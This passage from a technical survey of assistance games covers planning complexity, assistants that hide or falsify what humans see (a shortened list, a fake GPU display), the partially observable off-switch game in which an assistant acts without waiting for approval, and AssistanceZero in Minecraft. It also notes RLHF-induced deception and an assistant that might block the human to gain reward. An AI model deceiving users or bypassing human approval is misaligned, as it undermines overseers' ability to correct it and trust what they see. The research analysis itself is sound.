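- **The routine sharing is quasi-classical.** Without this, planning is PSPACE-hard, because extra messages may be too expensive to fill the gaps.
- **The decision to send a message depends only on common information.** Otherwise it is NP-hard. The human may report the taste every ten minutes, but may not speak up only when the soup tastes bad.
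- **Players don't learn of actions that have no effect on the world.** If they do, planning is NP-hard. A tap on the counter doesn't change the soup, but it could serve as a code.
- **If you leave out any one player, the others' observations still distinguish every pair of beliefs about the state.** Without this, planning is PSPACE-hard, because a player can change the world without the others noticing.

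When all four conditions and observability hold, the planner finds a nearly optimal policy in quasi-polynomial time for eight routine sharing patterns. Some of these patterns need further conditions like those in the table.

Liu and colleagues tested a learning version on the tiger task and a small grid task, with agents routinely sharing information after a one-step delay. In the ten-step tiger task, the average reward after subtracting message penalties was 3.31 without extra messages, 3.37 with a penalty of 0.1 per shared item, and 3.69 with a penalty of 0.01. Full sharing without a penalty raised it to 3.87. In the grid task, extra messages with a low penalty raised the reward from 0.73 to 1.03, but full sharing without a penalty lowered it to 0.15. More information can't lower the reward of the best joint policy, so the learning algorithm must have failed to find a good one.

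### What happens when the goal is hidden too

One can apply these theorems to an assistance game by treating the goal θ as a part of the state that only the human sees. The players' combined observations then include θ, so the goal satisfies the observability condition. But in every sharing pattern in the table, the human reports all their observations, including θ, after at most a short delay. Under a one-step delay, the assistant knows the dish by the second step. The theorems cover a human who shares this much, but the goal then stays hidden only briefly, if at all.

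If the human never names the dish, the assistant has to infer it from their actions. The problem this causes depends on whether the planner also chooses the human's policy.

A human with a fixed policy is part of the environment, so the assistant is the only decision maker and strategy-independence holds automatically. But the assistant then has to learn the goal from the human's behaviour, which may reveal little about it. For the human with β = 2 in the two-step kitchen, whose first moves were tabulated earlier, κ is about 0.38. The factor $\kappa^{-4}$ in the memory requirement is then about 48, compared with about 4 for the salt probe. If the human starts with bread whichever dish they want, κ is 0, as it is for the coin-tossing human that Fern and colleagues used to prove PSPACE-hardness.

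The constant is also 0 whenever there are more goals than human actions, because the condition compares whole beliefs. Suppose someone who wants dish A always reaches left, someone who wants B always reaches right, and someone who wants C does each half the time. An assistant certain of C then predicts the same chances for the next move as one that thinks A and B are equally likely. An assistant that watched several moves could still identify the goal, since only a person who wants C would reach both ways. Observability is therefore a stronger condition than necessary when the goal never changes. Chen and colleagues' condition compares goals only in pairs, so it allows more goals than actions, though their hidden-goal problems have a fully visible state.

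A few uninformative steps may not matter if the human soon gives new evidence. But if an early tomato was the only evidence about the dish, the assistant would need to keep a permanent note of what it inferred. Liu and Zhang's main planning theorem allows any summary of the common information that predicts rewards and new shared information well enough on average. One would still have to prove that the note stays accurate and small.

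If the planner also chooses the human's policy, beliefs about the goal are no longer strategy-independent, because what bread reveals about the goal depends on the human's prescription. The structure isn't quasi-classical either, because what goes into the pot depends on the human's knowledge of θ, which the assistant lacks. The communication theorem also doesn't apply because the assistant can't use its own observations to distinguish between beliefs about θ. The theorem also rules out the agreement in which silence means a sandwich, because the decision to speak would depend on the goal.

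These failures don't prove that planning is hard in every such game. The fully visible two-step kitchen isn't quasi-classical, yet the coordinator could solve it by checking fewer than 2,000 cases. The same approach extends to a partly hidden world if the cooks share every observation of the world at once, so that the goal is still the only private information. Suppose also that the starting state gives no hint of the goal and that the goal doesn't affect how the world changes or what the players observe. Given the common information $c$, the belief then splits into two factors:

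$$P(s,\theta\mid c)=P(s\mid c)\cdot P(\theta\mid c).$$

This works because, once both players know which action the human took, the reason for it has no further effect on the soup. The planner can estimate the state of the soup from recent history and keep a separate, permanent list of the goals that the human's actions haven't ruled out. With two dishes there are three possible lists, so the number of summaries at most triples. Planning therefore takes quasi-polynomial time for any fixed number of goals, though the numbers of lists and prescriptions grow exponentially as goals are added.

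If the human makes mistakes, a list of possible goals isn't enough, and the planner has to track a probability for every goal. If the human also doesn't share what they taste, the belief may no longer split into separate beliefs about the goal and the world. When the human adds salt, the assistant can't tell whether the soup was bland or the human wants a saltier dish.

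## What changes when the assistant can affect what the human sees?

An assistant that searches the web may pass on only a summary, and one that runs a program can decide whether to show the log. Assistants have no such control when the human always sees the full state of the world. Emmons and colleagues asked whether an assistant that shares the human's goal would ever choose to show the human less than it could, and found three reasons why it might.

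### When an assistant interferes

Suppose the assistant can set an oven's display to show either the exact temperature or only "hot" or "cold". The exact display is more informative, because anyone who reads it can work out what the other display would have shown. In general, a signal with probabilities $P(o\mid s)$ is at least as informative as one with probabilities $\hat P(\hat o\mid s)$ if some rule $F$, possibly a random one, turns the first into the second without knowing the state:

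$$\hat P(\hat o\mid s)=\sum_o F(\hat o\mid o)\,P(o\mid s)\qquad\text{for every state } s.$$

It is strictly more informative if no rule works in the other direction.

An assistant's action is observation-interfering if another available action has the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but gives the human a strictly more informative signal whatever the human does. Choosing the "hot" or "cold" display is therefore interference, but leaving the display off to save electricity wouldn't be if the saving counts towards the reward.

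Often the assistant has no reason to interfere with what the human sees. In one example, it installs software on a remote machine, and the installation works half the time. The assistant can switch on a log that shows the result. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without the log, running the experiment would earn −0.5 on average, so the human doesn't run it and the pair earns 0. With the log, the human runs it only after a success, and the pair earns 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore switches on the log, even though this reveals its failures. By contrast, *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability* shows that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train assistants on people's judgements, can lead to deception when people see only part of what happened.

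Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant sees nothing the human doesn't, some optimal joint policy never uses an interfering action. If the assistant interferes under an optimal joint policy, it can instead take the more informative alternative to each interfering action. The human can then apply the rule $F$ privately and act on the result. For example, a human who reads 183 degrees can act as if the display had shown "hot". The pair earns the same reward as before, so the new policy is also optimal.

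This argument works only if the human knows when the assistant would have interfered. If that depends on something only the assistant has seen, the human can't reproduce the interference.

### A shorter list that tells the human more

The first reason to interfere is that the assistant may have no other way to pass on what it knows. In Emmons and colleagues' example, the human wants to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips. A list shows which of ten versions are available, but only the assistant knows which work with the machine's other software. The assistant can't send a message, but it can remove versions from the list. The pair earns 1 if the human installs a version that is available and compatible, and 0 otherwise.

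Suppose that every combination with at least one workable version is equally likely. If the assistant shows the full list, the human has to guess among the available versions and succeeds with probability

$$\frac{(2^{10}-1)\cdot 2^9}{4^{10}-3^{10}}\approx 0.53.$$

If the assistant removes every incompatible version, the human always succeeds without having to decode anything, because every version still on the list works. Only one of the assistant's 1,024 possible actions removes nothing, and no optimal joint policy uses that action every time.

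This reason to interfere disappears if the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed. At least one optimal joint policy then involves no interference. But Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter even for assistants that can send text, because messages take people time and effort, and people may misunderstand them.

### Why this fits the value of information

Extra information can't hurt a single decision maker who uses it well. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents Blackwell's theorem, which makes this rule precise. Under the theorem, one signal is at least as informative as another if and only if every such decision maker, whatever their prior and payoffs, would do at least as well with the first signal as with the second.

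The shortened list only seems to break this rule. A human who knows how the assistant chose the versions learns from it which ones are compatible, and nobody could work that out from the full list. Neither list is more informative than the other, so the theorem doesn't favour the full one.

Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for a whole policy. A policy interferes if the assistant could replace its rule for some step with one that has the same effect on the world and the reward but gives a more informative signal to a human who knows the rule. Removing versions at random is interference by this definition, but removing incompatible versions isn't. Doing nothing can also be interference. For example, an assistant that knows a door is locked withholds information if it could show this by trying the handle in front of the human but doesn't.

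With this definition, they prove that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal joint policy in which the assistant doesn't interfere. They choose the assistant's rule one step at a time. Among the rules that still allow the best possible reward, they take the one that would leave a human who acts at random with the least average uncertainty (entropy) about the state. A more informative rule would reduce this uncertainty further and still allow the best reward, because the human could ignore the extra detail. This would contradict the choice of rule, so no more informative rule exists.

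Earlier work had proved similar results for games with a single step. Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2010), in *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests*, showed when one set of signals is better than another for players with a common interest. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003), in *Positive value of information in games*, identified a class of games in which every player gains from more information, and showed that this guarantee can fail when no single outcome is best for everyone. A third party with opposed interests can make it fail. In an example from Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, an informed AI that shares its user's goal lowers the user's payoff from 3 to 2 because an attacker anticipates its advice.

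### A false choice that reveals a preference

The second reason to interfere arises when the human won't give up any immediate reward to teach the assistant. In Emmons and colleagues' example, the human picks one of two computers for a job, and the assistant later picks one for another job. Some computers are built around graphics processors (GPUs) and others around ordinary processors (CPUs) made by Intel or AMD. To the human, the right choice between GPU and CPU is worth 10 in the later job, and the right brand of CPU is worth 1 now.

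If the human is choosing between two computers with CPUs, the choice reveals only which brand they prefer. But the assistant can make one computer look like it has a GPU, and the choice then reveals the preference that matters later. The table assumes that all preferences are equally likely.

| What the players do | Reward now | Reward later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant shows the truth, human picks the preferred brand | 1 | 5 | 6 |
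| Assistant shows a false GPU machine, human picks the preferred type | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Assistant shows the truth, human uses a code | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Assistant shows the truth, human also states the preferred type | 1 | 10 | 11 |

In the third row, the players have agreed that choosing the first computer means "GPU" and choosing the second means "CPU". This works as well as the false display and involves no interference, but the human must follow the code and ignore the brands they see, which Emmons and colleagues consider implausible. In this game, every optimal joint policy requires either a human who follows such a code or an assistant that interferes even by the whole-policy definition.

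The false display can work even if the human isn't fooled. Someone who suspects that both computers have CPUs, but can't tell which brand is which, loses nothing by choosing as if the GPU were real.

A free channel for stating preferences removes this reason to interfere. Emmons and colleagues' theorem assumes channels in both directions, because an assistant with private information might otherwise interfere for the first reason. With both channels, there is an optimal joint policy in which the human takes the best immediate reward and the assistant never interferes. Emmons and colleagues note that one question would be enough if the assistant had only one decision to make, but that asking before every decision would be a burden.

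### A summary instead of the manual

The third reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose a human must choose between two options for a computer command. The worse option is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show a full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which only identifies the better option. A perfect decision maker would choose correctly with either, but the results differ for a Boltzmann-rational human with β = 1.

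| What the human reads | Chance of choosing correctly | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, better option worth 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Manual, better option worth 1 | 73.1% | 0.73 |
| Manual, average of both cases | 86.5% | 3.86 |
| Summary, better option worth 4 on average | 98.2% | 3.93 |

The manual makes the human careless when the difference is small and only slightly more careful when it is large. The summary hides which case applies, so the human is careful in both. Neither player has private information here, so the assistant interferes only because of the human's mistakes. For any β, some game gives the assistant an incentive to interfere, because rescaling the rewards has the same effect as changing β.

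In this game, the manual is better when β is below about 0.77. At β = 0.5, the manual earns 3.71 and the summary earns 3.52. Above that threshold, the summary is better by at most about 0.09, and its advantage shrinks to zero as the human becomes perfectly reliable. Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that extra information doesn't hurt when β is small enough, but does hurt when β is large if the information reveals only how much better the best action is.

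The example is weak evidence for giving real people summaries. Emmons and colleagues motivate it by saying that a long manual is easier to misread, but their calculation doesn't include reading difficulty. The result depends entirely on the assumption that people make more mistakes when less is at stake.

### How much should the assistant hide?

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which hiding something both conveys and destroys information. A human chooses among five products, each worth the sum of two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1. The human sees the first number for every product, and the assistant sees the second for some of them. The assistant must hide a fixed number of products, and it does best by hiding those with the lowest second numbers, counting any number it hasn't seen as 0.5. The human then picks from the rest, with a Boltzmann-rational preference for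 high first numbers. They ran 30,000 trials for each setting.

When the assistant had no private information, each additional product it hid lowered the reward. The more second numbers it saw, the more products it was worth hiding, up to a point. The average rewards can be calculated exactly for a human who always picks the product that looks best.

| Products hidden | Assistant sees none | Assistant sees two | Assistant sees all five |
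|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

Even an assistant that sees the second number for all five products should leave the human two or three to choose from, because only the human knows the first numbers. In the simulations with two private observations, an almost random human (β = 0.01) did best when the assistant hid four products, which made the choice for the human. In this game, the assistant can communicate only by hiding products, and the human infers nothing from which ones are hidden.

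### Guarantees that need a fully visible world

Several earlier results rely on the human knowing everything the assistant knows. In the games of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, for example, the human can compute the assistant's belief about the goal. Once the assistant has private observations, the human can only estimate that belief. The 63 percent guarantee of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also assumes that only the human has private information.

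A guarantee about deference can also fail. In the off-switch game, an assistant can act, switch itself off, or wait for the human to approve or stop the action. If a rational human sees everything, always waiting is optimal. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that this can fail if the assistant observes anything the human doesn't. In their example, only the human knows whether a computer runs the old or new version of an operating system, and only the assistant knows which version a file-deleting program suits. Always waiting gives an average utility of 1, while the best joint policy gives 1.75. Under that policy, the assistant runs programs for the old version without asking, since a mismatch does little harm, and waits only with programs for the new version, which could crash the old one.

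### What the human must know about the assistant

Emmons and colleagues prove that a human who knows the game and the assistant's policy can form calibrated beliefs about the world even if the assistant interferes. A person's beliefs are calibrated if, for example, things they consider 70 percent likely happen 70 percent of the time. The human forms these beliefs by treating the assistant as part of the environment and updating by Bayes' rule. Interference can leave the human less certain, but it doesn't bias their beliefs, so Emmons and colleagues avoid calling it deception.

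Knowing the assistant's policy matters because the same observation can mean opposite things. In the installation example, a blank screen means failure if the assistant shows the log only after a success, and success if it shows the log only after a failure. A human who knows which rule the assistant follows earns 0.5 on average under either one. But if the human expects to see only failures and the assistant shows only successes, the human runs the experiment every time and earns −0.5 on average.

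If the assistant's policy changes between games, the human needs either to know the original policy and the rule for updating it, or to have a calibrated prior over possible policies. The calculation is still demanding because, in the proof, the human tracks every past state of the world and everything the assistant might have observed, so the number of possibilities can grow with every step.

Experiments suggest that many people don't make this kind of inference even in simple settings. Enke's *What You See Is All There Is* found that a substantial fraction of participants considered only the information in front of them and ignored how it had been selected. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) found strong evidence of the same neglect in an investment game where people learned from others' results. This neglect wouldn't matter for someone choosing from the shortened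 list of CUDA versions, who succeeds by taking the list at face value, but it would matter for someone looking at a blank log.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a disclosure experiment in which many people weren't suspicious enough of withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. Users of an assistant may never get such feedback if they don't find out what it hid. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could disclose when they interfere and let users override them. For example, the assistant could tell the user that the shortened list leaves out seven incompatible versions and offer to show them.

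## What makes long tasks and large goal sets manageable?

Planning to help someone gets harder as the task gets longer and as the number of goals the person might have grows. The two-step kitchen example has a short task and few possible goals. A person renovating a house may need help for months and could want any of an astronomical number of designs. Long tasks are usually easier to handle than large goal sets, because rewards in the distant future often matter little. Too many possible goals can make planning intractable even when the task takes only a few steps.

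### Tasks without an end

A planner can in principle try every plan if the horizon is finite, but not if the task never ends. Madani et al. proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (1999) that no algorithm can decide, for every infinite-horizon POMDP, whether some policy earns at least a given reward. This holds with or without discounting, and Bernstein and colleagues note that it also holds for Dec-POMDPs, since a POMDP is a Dec-POMDP with one player.

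A search through longer and longer plans will eventually find one that beats the target, if such a plan exists. If none exists, the search may go on forever, and no general test can determine when the planner should give up.

Discounting removes most of the practical difficulty of long tasks. Suppose γ = 0.9 and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. The total discounted reward is then at most 10, and the steps after the 35th contribute at most about 0.25. A planner that looks 35 steps ahead can therefore compute the best possible reward to within about 0.25, and looking further shrinks the error. The only question it may never settle is whether the best possible reward exactly equals the target.

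Restricting the policy can also make the problem easier. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) shows that the discounted question becomes NP-complete if the policy may depend only on the latest observation, which makes it a short table. But an assistant that forgets all earlier observations can't gather evidence about a goal.

Without discounting, even a rough answer can be impossible to compute. Suppose all that matters is whether the pair ever finishes the dish. In *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) recall that for general POMDPs, no algorithm can tell whether the best chance of success is above 2/3 or below 1/3. They prove that an algorithm can approximate this chance as closely as desired if the current state, action and observation together always determine the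 next state.

A fixed hidden goal meets this condition if the world is visible and the human follows a known policy. The assistant sees everything in the next state except the goal, which never changes, so a goal it has ruled out stays ruled out. If the assistant stays in one part of the world for long enough, it can distinguish the remaining goals with any desired confidence, unless they look alike there. Goals that look alike don't cause endless new beliefs, because nothing the assistant sees there changes their relative probabilities. However, the theorem only covers whether an algorithm can compute a solution, not how long it would take.

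### Covering the beliefs with a grid

If the world is visible, the assistant needs one probability per goal. These sum to 1, so a belief over |Θ| goals has |Θ| − 1 free numbers, however long the task lasts. A human who never errs can lead the assistant to only finitely many beliefs, but one who makes mistakes can lead it to infinitely many. The planner can deal with this by rounding each belief to a point on a grid. With probabilities in steps of 1/m, the grid has

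$$\binom{m+|\Theta|-1}{|\Theta|-1}$$

points. The table uses steps of 0.1 and measures the rounding error by the sum of the absolute differences, which is at most 2 for any two beliefs.

| Goals | Free numbers | Grid points | Largest rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 11 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 2 | 66 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 9 | 92,378 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 19 | about 20 million | 1.00 |

The last column matters as much as the number of points. If 20 goals are equally likely, each has probability 0.05, and the nearest grid points give ten of them 0.1 and the other ten 0. The planner would rule out half the goals before the human had moved. To round beliefs over ten goals as accurately as beliefs over three, it would need a grid with steps of about 0.026 and about 1.4 billion points.

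Rounding works because similar beliefs have similar values. In *What Makes Some POMDP Problems Easy to Approximate?*, Hsu, Lee and Rong show that if two beliefs differ by δ, their optimal values differ by at most $R_{\max}\,\delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest one-step reward. They measure a problem's difficulty by its covering number $C(\delta)$, the smallest number of balls of radius δ that cover every belief the decision maker could reach.

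Their planner explores a tree of possible futures. When it meets a belief within δ of one it has already evaluated at the same depth, it reuses that value and goes no deeper. Discounting limits the depth of the tree, and the covering number limits its width. To find the value of the starting belief with an error of at most ε, the planner needs time proportional to

$$h\cdot C(\delta/2)^2,\qquad h=\log_\gamma\frac{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}{2R_{\max}},\qquad \delta=\frac{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon}{2\gamma R_{\max}},$$

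if the numbers of states, actions and observations stay fixed. With γ = 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and ε = 0.5, the depth is about 35 steps and δ is about 0.003. A grid that fine has roughly 116,000 points for three goals, but 5.6 × 10²³ for ten.

The number of world states matters much less. Applied to a human with a fixed policy in a visible world, a bound by Hsu and colleagues gives a covering number of at most

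$$|S|\cdot\left(\frac{|\Theta|}{\delta}\right)^{|\Theta|}.$$

This limit doubles when the number of states doubles, but the number of goals appears in its exponent. This is consistent with Fern and colleagues' hardness proof for fixed humans, which adds a goal for each clause of its formula.

*POMDPs for Robotic Tasks with Mixed Observability* (Ong, Png and colleagues, 2009) presents a planner built around the division between visible and hidden parts. In its example, an underwater vehicle can be in any of 12,000 combinations of position, depth and orientation. If its instruments give its depth and orientation exactly, it needs a belief over only 100 horizontal positions. The planner then works with 120 separate sets of beliefs with 100 entries each, instead of one set with 12,000 entries. In the two-step kitchen, the same division gives 46 sets with two entries each.

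The method can also help even if no part of the state is perfectly visible, as long as sensor errors are small. Ong and colleagues treat the sensor's reading as the visible part and its error as the hidden part. With a soup thermometer that is never off by more than two degrees, there would be only a few possible errors to track.

Experiments support the covering number as a measure of difficulty. *Covering Number as a Complexity Measure for POMDP Planning and Learning* reports that on several small benchmarks, it was a far better measure than the number of states. Hsu and colleagues describe a pursuit task with 870 states, which their group's planner solved in under five seconds. The robot always knew its own position, so its beliefs were mainly about which of 29 cells the target was in.

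A small covering number helps only if it counts all the beliefs the assistant could reach. Hsu and colleagues prove that approximate planning is still NP-hard when the best policy leads to few beliefs but other policies lead to many. Planning becomes easy if someone gives the planner a set of points that covers the useful beliefs. So even if the human would quickly reveal the goal under the best policy, that policy may still be hard to find.

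### A house with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs

The Minecraft task of Laidlaw and colleagues has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, too many for any grid to cover the beliefs an assistant could hold about them. Their method, AssistanceZero, learns from simulated play instead, but it has no guarantees.

The building site has 11 × 10 × 10 locations, and each contains one of ten block types, including air. The human and the assistant can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. This gives more than 20,000 possible actions, though most are invalid at any moment. Only the human sees the design. The pair earns 1 for each correct block action and loses 1 for each wrong one, and a session can last up to 1,500 steps. The designs are houses that people built for an earlier study, and the researchers tested the assistant on houses it had not seen in training.

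The assistant can start helping before it knows much about the human's goal. For example, it can dig the foundation of a house with little knowledge of the house, though it needs to know much more to choose the final decorations.

Laidlaw and colleagues fix a model of the human first, so the assistant only has to find a best response to it. They recorded five people in 18 building sessions, half of them with an experienced player as assistant, and trained a network to imitate the builders. The imitator predicted people's actions well but built too slowly, finishing 41 percent of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80 percent for people. Combining the imitator with a search for rewarding actions raised its figure to 75 percent, and the researchers used the combined model to train their final assistant.

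The assistant's own network reads the history of the session and produces four things:

- a probability for each action the assistant might take,
- an estimate of the reward still to come,
- for each location, a probability for each block type in the finished house,
- a probability for each action the human might take next.

The assistant runs a tree search to choose an action. It tries a promising action, draws a human action from the predicted probabilities, and adds both to an imagined history. The network predicts the house again from this longer history, which gives an estimate of the reward. When the search reaches a new point in the tree, it uses the network's estimate of future reward instead of simulating the rest of the session. After many trials, the assistant favours the action the search tried most often.

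This handles the long horizon with a learned estimate, whereas Hsu and colleagues rely on discounting. Unlike QMDP, the search also accounts for learning during the task, because the human actions it simulates change the predicted house.

The training data come from simulated sessions in which the design is known, so the network can be trained to predict the house using the right answer and, separately, to choose the actions the search preferred. Laidlaw and colleagues think this separation explains why AssistanceZero succeeded where proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, failed. PPO has to use the same noisy reward to learn both to predict the house and to act on that prediction. Early in training, most blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even after extensive tuning, it contributed only 7 percent of the house when paired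 with the imitating human, compared with 27 percent for AssistanceZero.

One attempt to fix PPO was to reward the assistant only for the blocks it placed. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the human from building so it could place the blocks itself.

They also compared AssistanceZero with two assistants modelled on how companies train language models. One learned to predict builders' actions from 10,000 simulated sessions without seeing the design, and acted only when it was confident, like autocomplete. The other had further training on recordings of the experienced human assistant. The table gives averages over 1,000 sessions with the better human model.

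| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Autocomplete with expert training | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Turning off the search after training made no difference, so the search was useful mainly for teaching the network. But when the researchers trained a network without memory, its net contribution fell to about zero, because the network broke or misplaced as much as it built correctly.

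### Building with people

Sixteen people then each built a house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the expert-trained autocomplete, with AssistanceZero and with an experienced human player, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the autocomplete and 4.0 for the human player. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

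Participants especially liked that the assistant learned from corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, the assistant removed others itself. It did this without being programmed to, because it treated the human's actions as evidence about the whole house.

The study is small, and each participant worked on one house they had already practised. It is still stronger evidence than the simulations, because the assistant had trained only with a simulated human and had never seen the houses.

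### Eleven thousand numbers instead of 10⁴⁰⁰

AssistanceZero can handle so many goals mainly because it stores ten probabilities for each of 1,100 locations, or 11,000 numbers, rather than a probability for each whole house. This is a factored belief, in which the probability of a design is the product of the probabilities of its blocks. *Approximate Planning for Factored POMDPs using Belief State Simplification* (2013) had already used this idea to summarise a belief over $2^n$ states by the separate probabilities of $n$ features.

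A factored belief loses the connections between the parts of a goal. Suppose an assistant in the kitchen considers a sandwich and soup equally likely but keeps a separate belief for each ingredient. It gives even odds to one or two units of bread, and even odds to no tomatoes or two. Multiplying these gives each combination a probability of one quarter, so half the total probability goes to combinations that match neither dish, such as two units of bread with two tomatoes.

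Predicting each location separately does little harm in Minecraft because the reward is a sum over blocks, so the expected reward for placing stone at a location depends only on the probability that stone belongs there. The network also recalculates its prediction for every location from the full history, so a single stone block can raise the predicted probability of stone throughout the wall. If the human and assistant were rewarded only for a perfect house, separate probabilities wouldn't be enough, because the assistant would need to know which blocks go together.

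The reward also splits into one part for the human's action and one for the assistant's. The search can therefore score the assistant's action using the current prediction of the house, and the human's action using the prediction made after seeing that action, which makes the estimates less noisy. This wouldn't work in the two-step kitchen, where the value of adding bread depends on what the other cook adds.

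Finally, the method needs a simulated human and a large supply of realistic goals. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying it to chatbots by having one language model play a user with a task and another judge whether the task is done. The quality of the task collection and the simulated user would then limit how good the assistant could be.

### Short lists from a language model

An assistant can also avoid a huge goal set by considering only a few plausible goals at a time. If a person has just opened the oven, they probably want to put food in or take it out, and the assistant can ignore thousands of less likely goals. Two systems from 2026 use language models to suggest plausible goals. With three goals on the list, the assistant's belief again has only two free numbers, because the three probabilities must sum to one.

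Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, apply this to a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. A language model reads a description of the scene and proposes goals such as opening the oven. The system asks many times in parallel, groups the proposals that mean the same thing and discards those that came up only once. It stops reading proposals when

$$1-\frac{f_1}{n}\ \ge\ 0.95,$$

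where $n$ is the number of proposals so far and $f_1$ is the number that came up once. With 20 proposals, only one may be unique.

The robot then compares the person's joystick movements with the movement it would make for each goal and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. If one goal's probability exceeds 0.8, the robot starts to help. Its command gets a weight of only 10 percent, so the person can always override it. The language model keeps proposing new lists that reflect what the person has already done.

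Twelve people tried the system on household tasks. They succeeded about as often as without help and took about as long, but spent less of that time steering the robot. Eleven of the twelve preferred the system to steering without help and to two other assistance systems. In one scene the robot started with no skills for the tasks, so people had to do everything themselves the first time, and the robot learned from their movements.

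Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train a small language model to produce the goals and their probabilities together. Nobody has to label the true goals. For a list of goals $\theta_i$ with probabilities $q_i$, the training reward is

$$\sum_i q_i\log\big(P(\text{actions}\mid\theta_i)\,P(\theta_i)\big)-\sum_i q_i\log q_i .$$

For a given list, the best probabilities are those that Bayes' rule gives if the true goal is on it. The reward then equals the logarithm of

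$$\sum_i P(\text{actions}\mid\theta_i)\,P(\theta_i),$$

so the model gains by adding any distinct goal that helps to explain what the human did. The prior $P(\theta_i)$ keeps it from cheating. Without a prior, a goal that included every object in the house would explain almost any action.

In simulated household tasks, the trained four-billion-parameter model sped up the human's work by 19.1 percent, compared with 2.3 percent before training. Training it to give only its best guess produced a speedup of 10.3 percent, which suggests that considering several goals matters a great deal. With 12 real people, the speedup was 19.7 percent. Google's much larger Gemini 3 Flash reached 23.4 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant.

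### When the true goal is missing

Bayes' rule only compares the listed goals with one another. Suppose the list contains a sandwich and soup, but the human is making a tomato salad. With β = 2 in the kitchen's simple model, the first tomato raises the probability of soup from 0.50 to 0.88, and a second tomato, if it is equally strong evidence, raises it to 0.98. The assistant becomes nearly certain of a goal the human never had. More evidence won't correct the mistake, because no listed goal is right. The entropy limit on refused offers also no longer applies.

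An assistant can guard against this by checking whether any goal on the list explains the human's behaviour well. Fu and colleagues check this using the angles between the joystick movement and the robot's proposed movements. If all the angles are greater than 90 degrees, meaning the person is moving away from every goal, the robot gives back full control and the language model takes the failure into account in its next list.

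This check misses some cases. If the list has two goals and the person keeps moving at 80 degrees to the path for one and 100 degrees to the path for the other, the first goal passes the check even though neither explains the movement well. With β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the first goal reaches the robot's threshold of 0.8 after four updates. The low weight on the robot's commands limits the damage, but it also limits how much the robot can help when its guess is right.

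The stopping rule for proposals doesn't solve the problem either, because it estimates how likely the language model is to propose a new goal, not how likely the person is to have a goal that isn't on the list. If the model never proposes using a saucepan as a drum, estimated coverage can reach 100% with that goal missing.

MindZero treats its list of possible goals as complete, so their probabilities sum to 1 even if every goal is wrong. Its training encourages better lists, but the probabilities don't show when a particular list has failed. A designer could add a "something else" entry that assigns a modest probability to every action. This entry would gain weight whenever the listed goals predicted the human's behaviour badly, and the assistant could then wait or ask. The designer would still have to decide how a person with an unknown goal is likely to act.

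### When the goal changes

The assistance game assumes that θ never changes, but people finish tasks and start new ones, or change their minds. Predictable changes cause little trouble. *POMDP-lite for Robust Robot Planning under Uncertainty* studies problems where the hidden part stays constant or changes deterministically, and shows that they are equivalent to a set of ordinary MDPs, one for each value of a hidden parameter. The approximation theorem of Fijalkow and colleagues also allows the hidden part to change if the current state, the action and the observation determine its new value, so it covers a human who always wants tea after finishing the soup.

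Random changes make old evidence less useful. Suppose the human switches between soup and a sandwich with probability 0.05 at each step. If the assistant is certain of soup now and learns nothing more, its belief in soup after $n$ steps is

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,(0.9)^n,$$

which is 0.67 after ten steps. The assistant can never settle the question for good. On the other hand, it no longer needs to remember an early tomato for the whole task, so a planner with a short memory loses less.

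A rule that permanently eliminates goals is a poor choice when the user's goal can change. Fern and colleagues' assistant would never again offer a folder it had ruled out, even if the user now wanted it. Fu and colleagues avoid this by replacing the list of possible goals as the task goes on, though the changes they handle are mostly from one step of a job to the next, such as opening the oven and then putting food inside.

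Planning becomes much harder if the assistant's actions affect how the goal changes, because one can then rewrite any POMDP as an assistance game with a fixed human. The hidden state becomes the goal, and the human's actions serve as the observations. All the general hardness results for POMDPs therefore apply again, including the impossibility of approximating the chance of eventual success.

### When the assistant changes the goal

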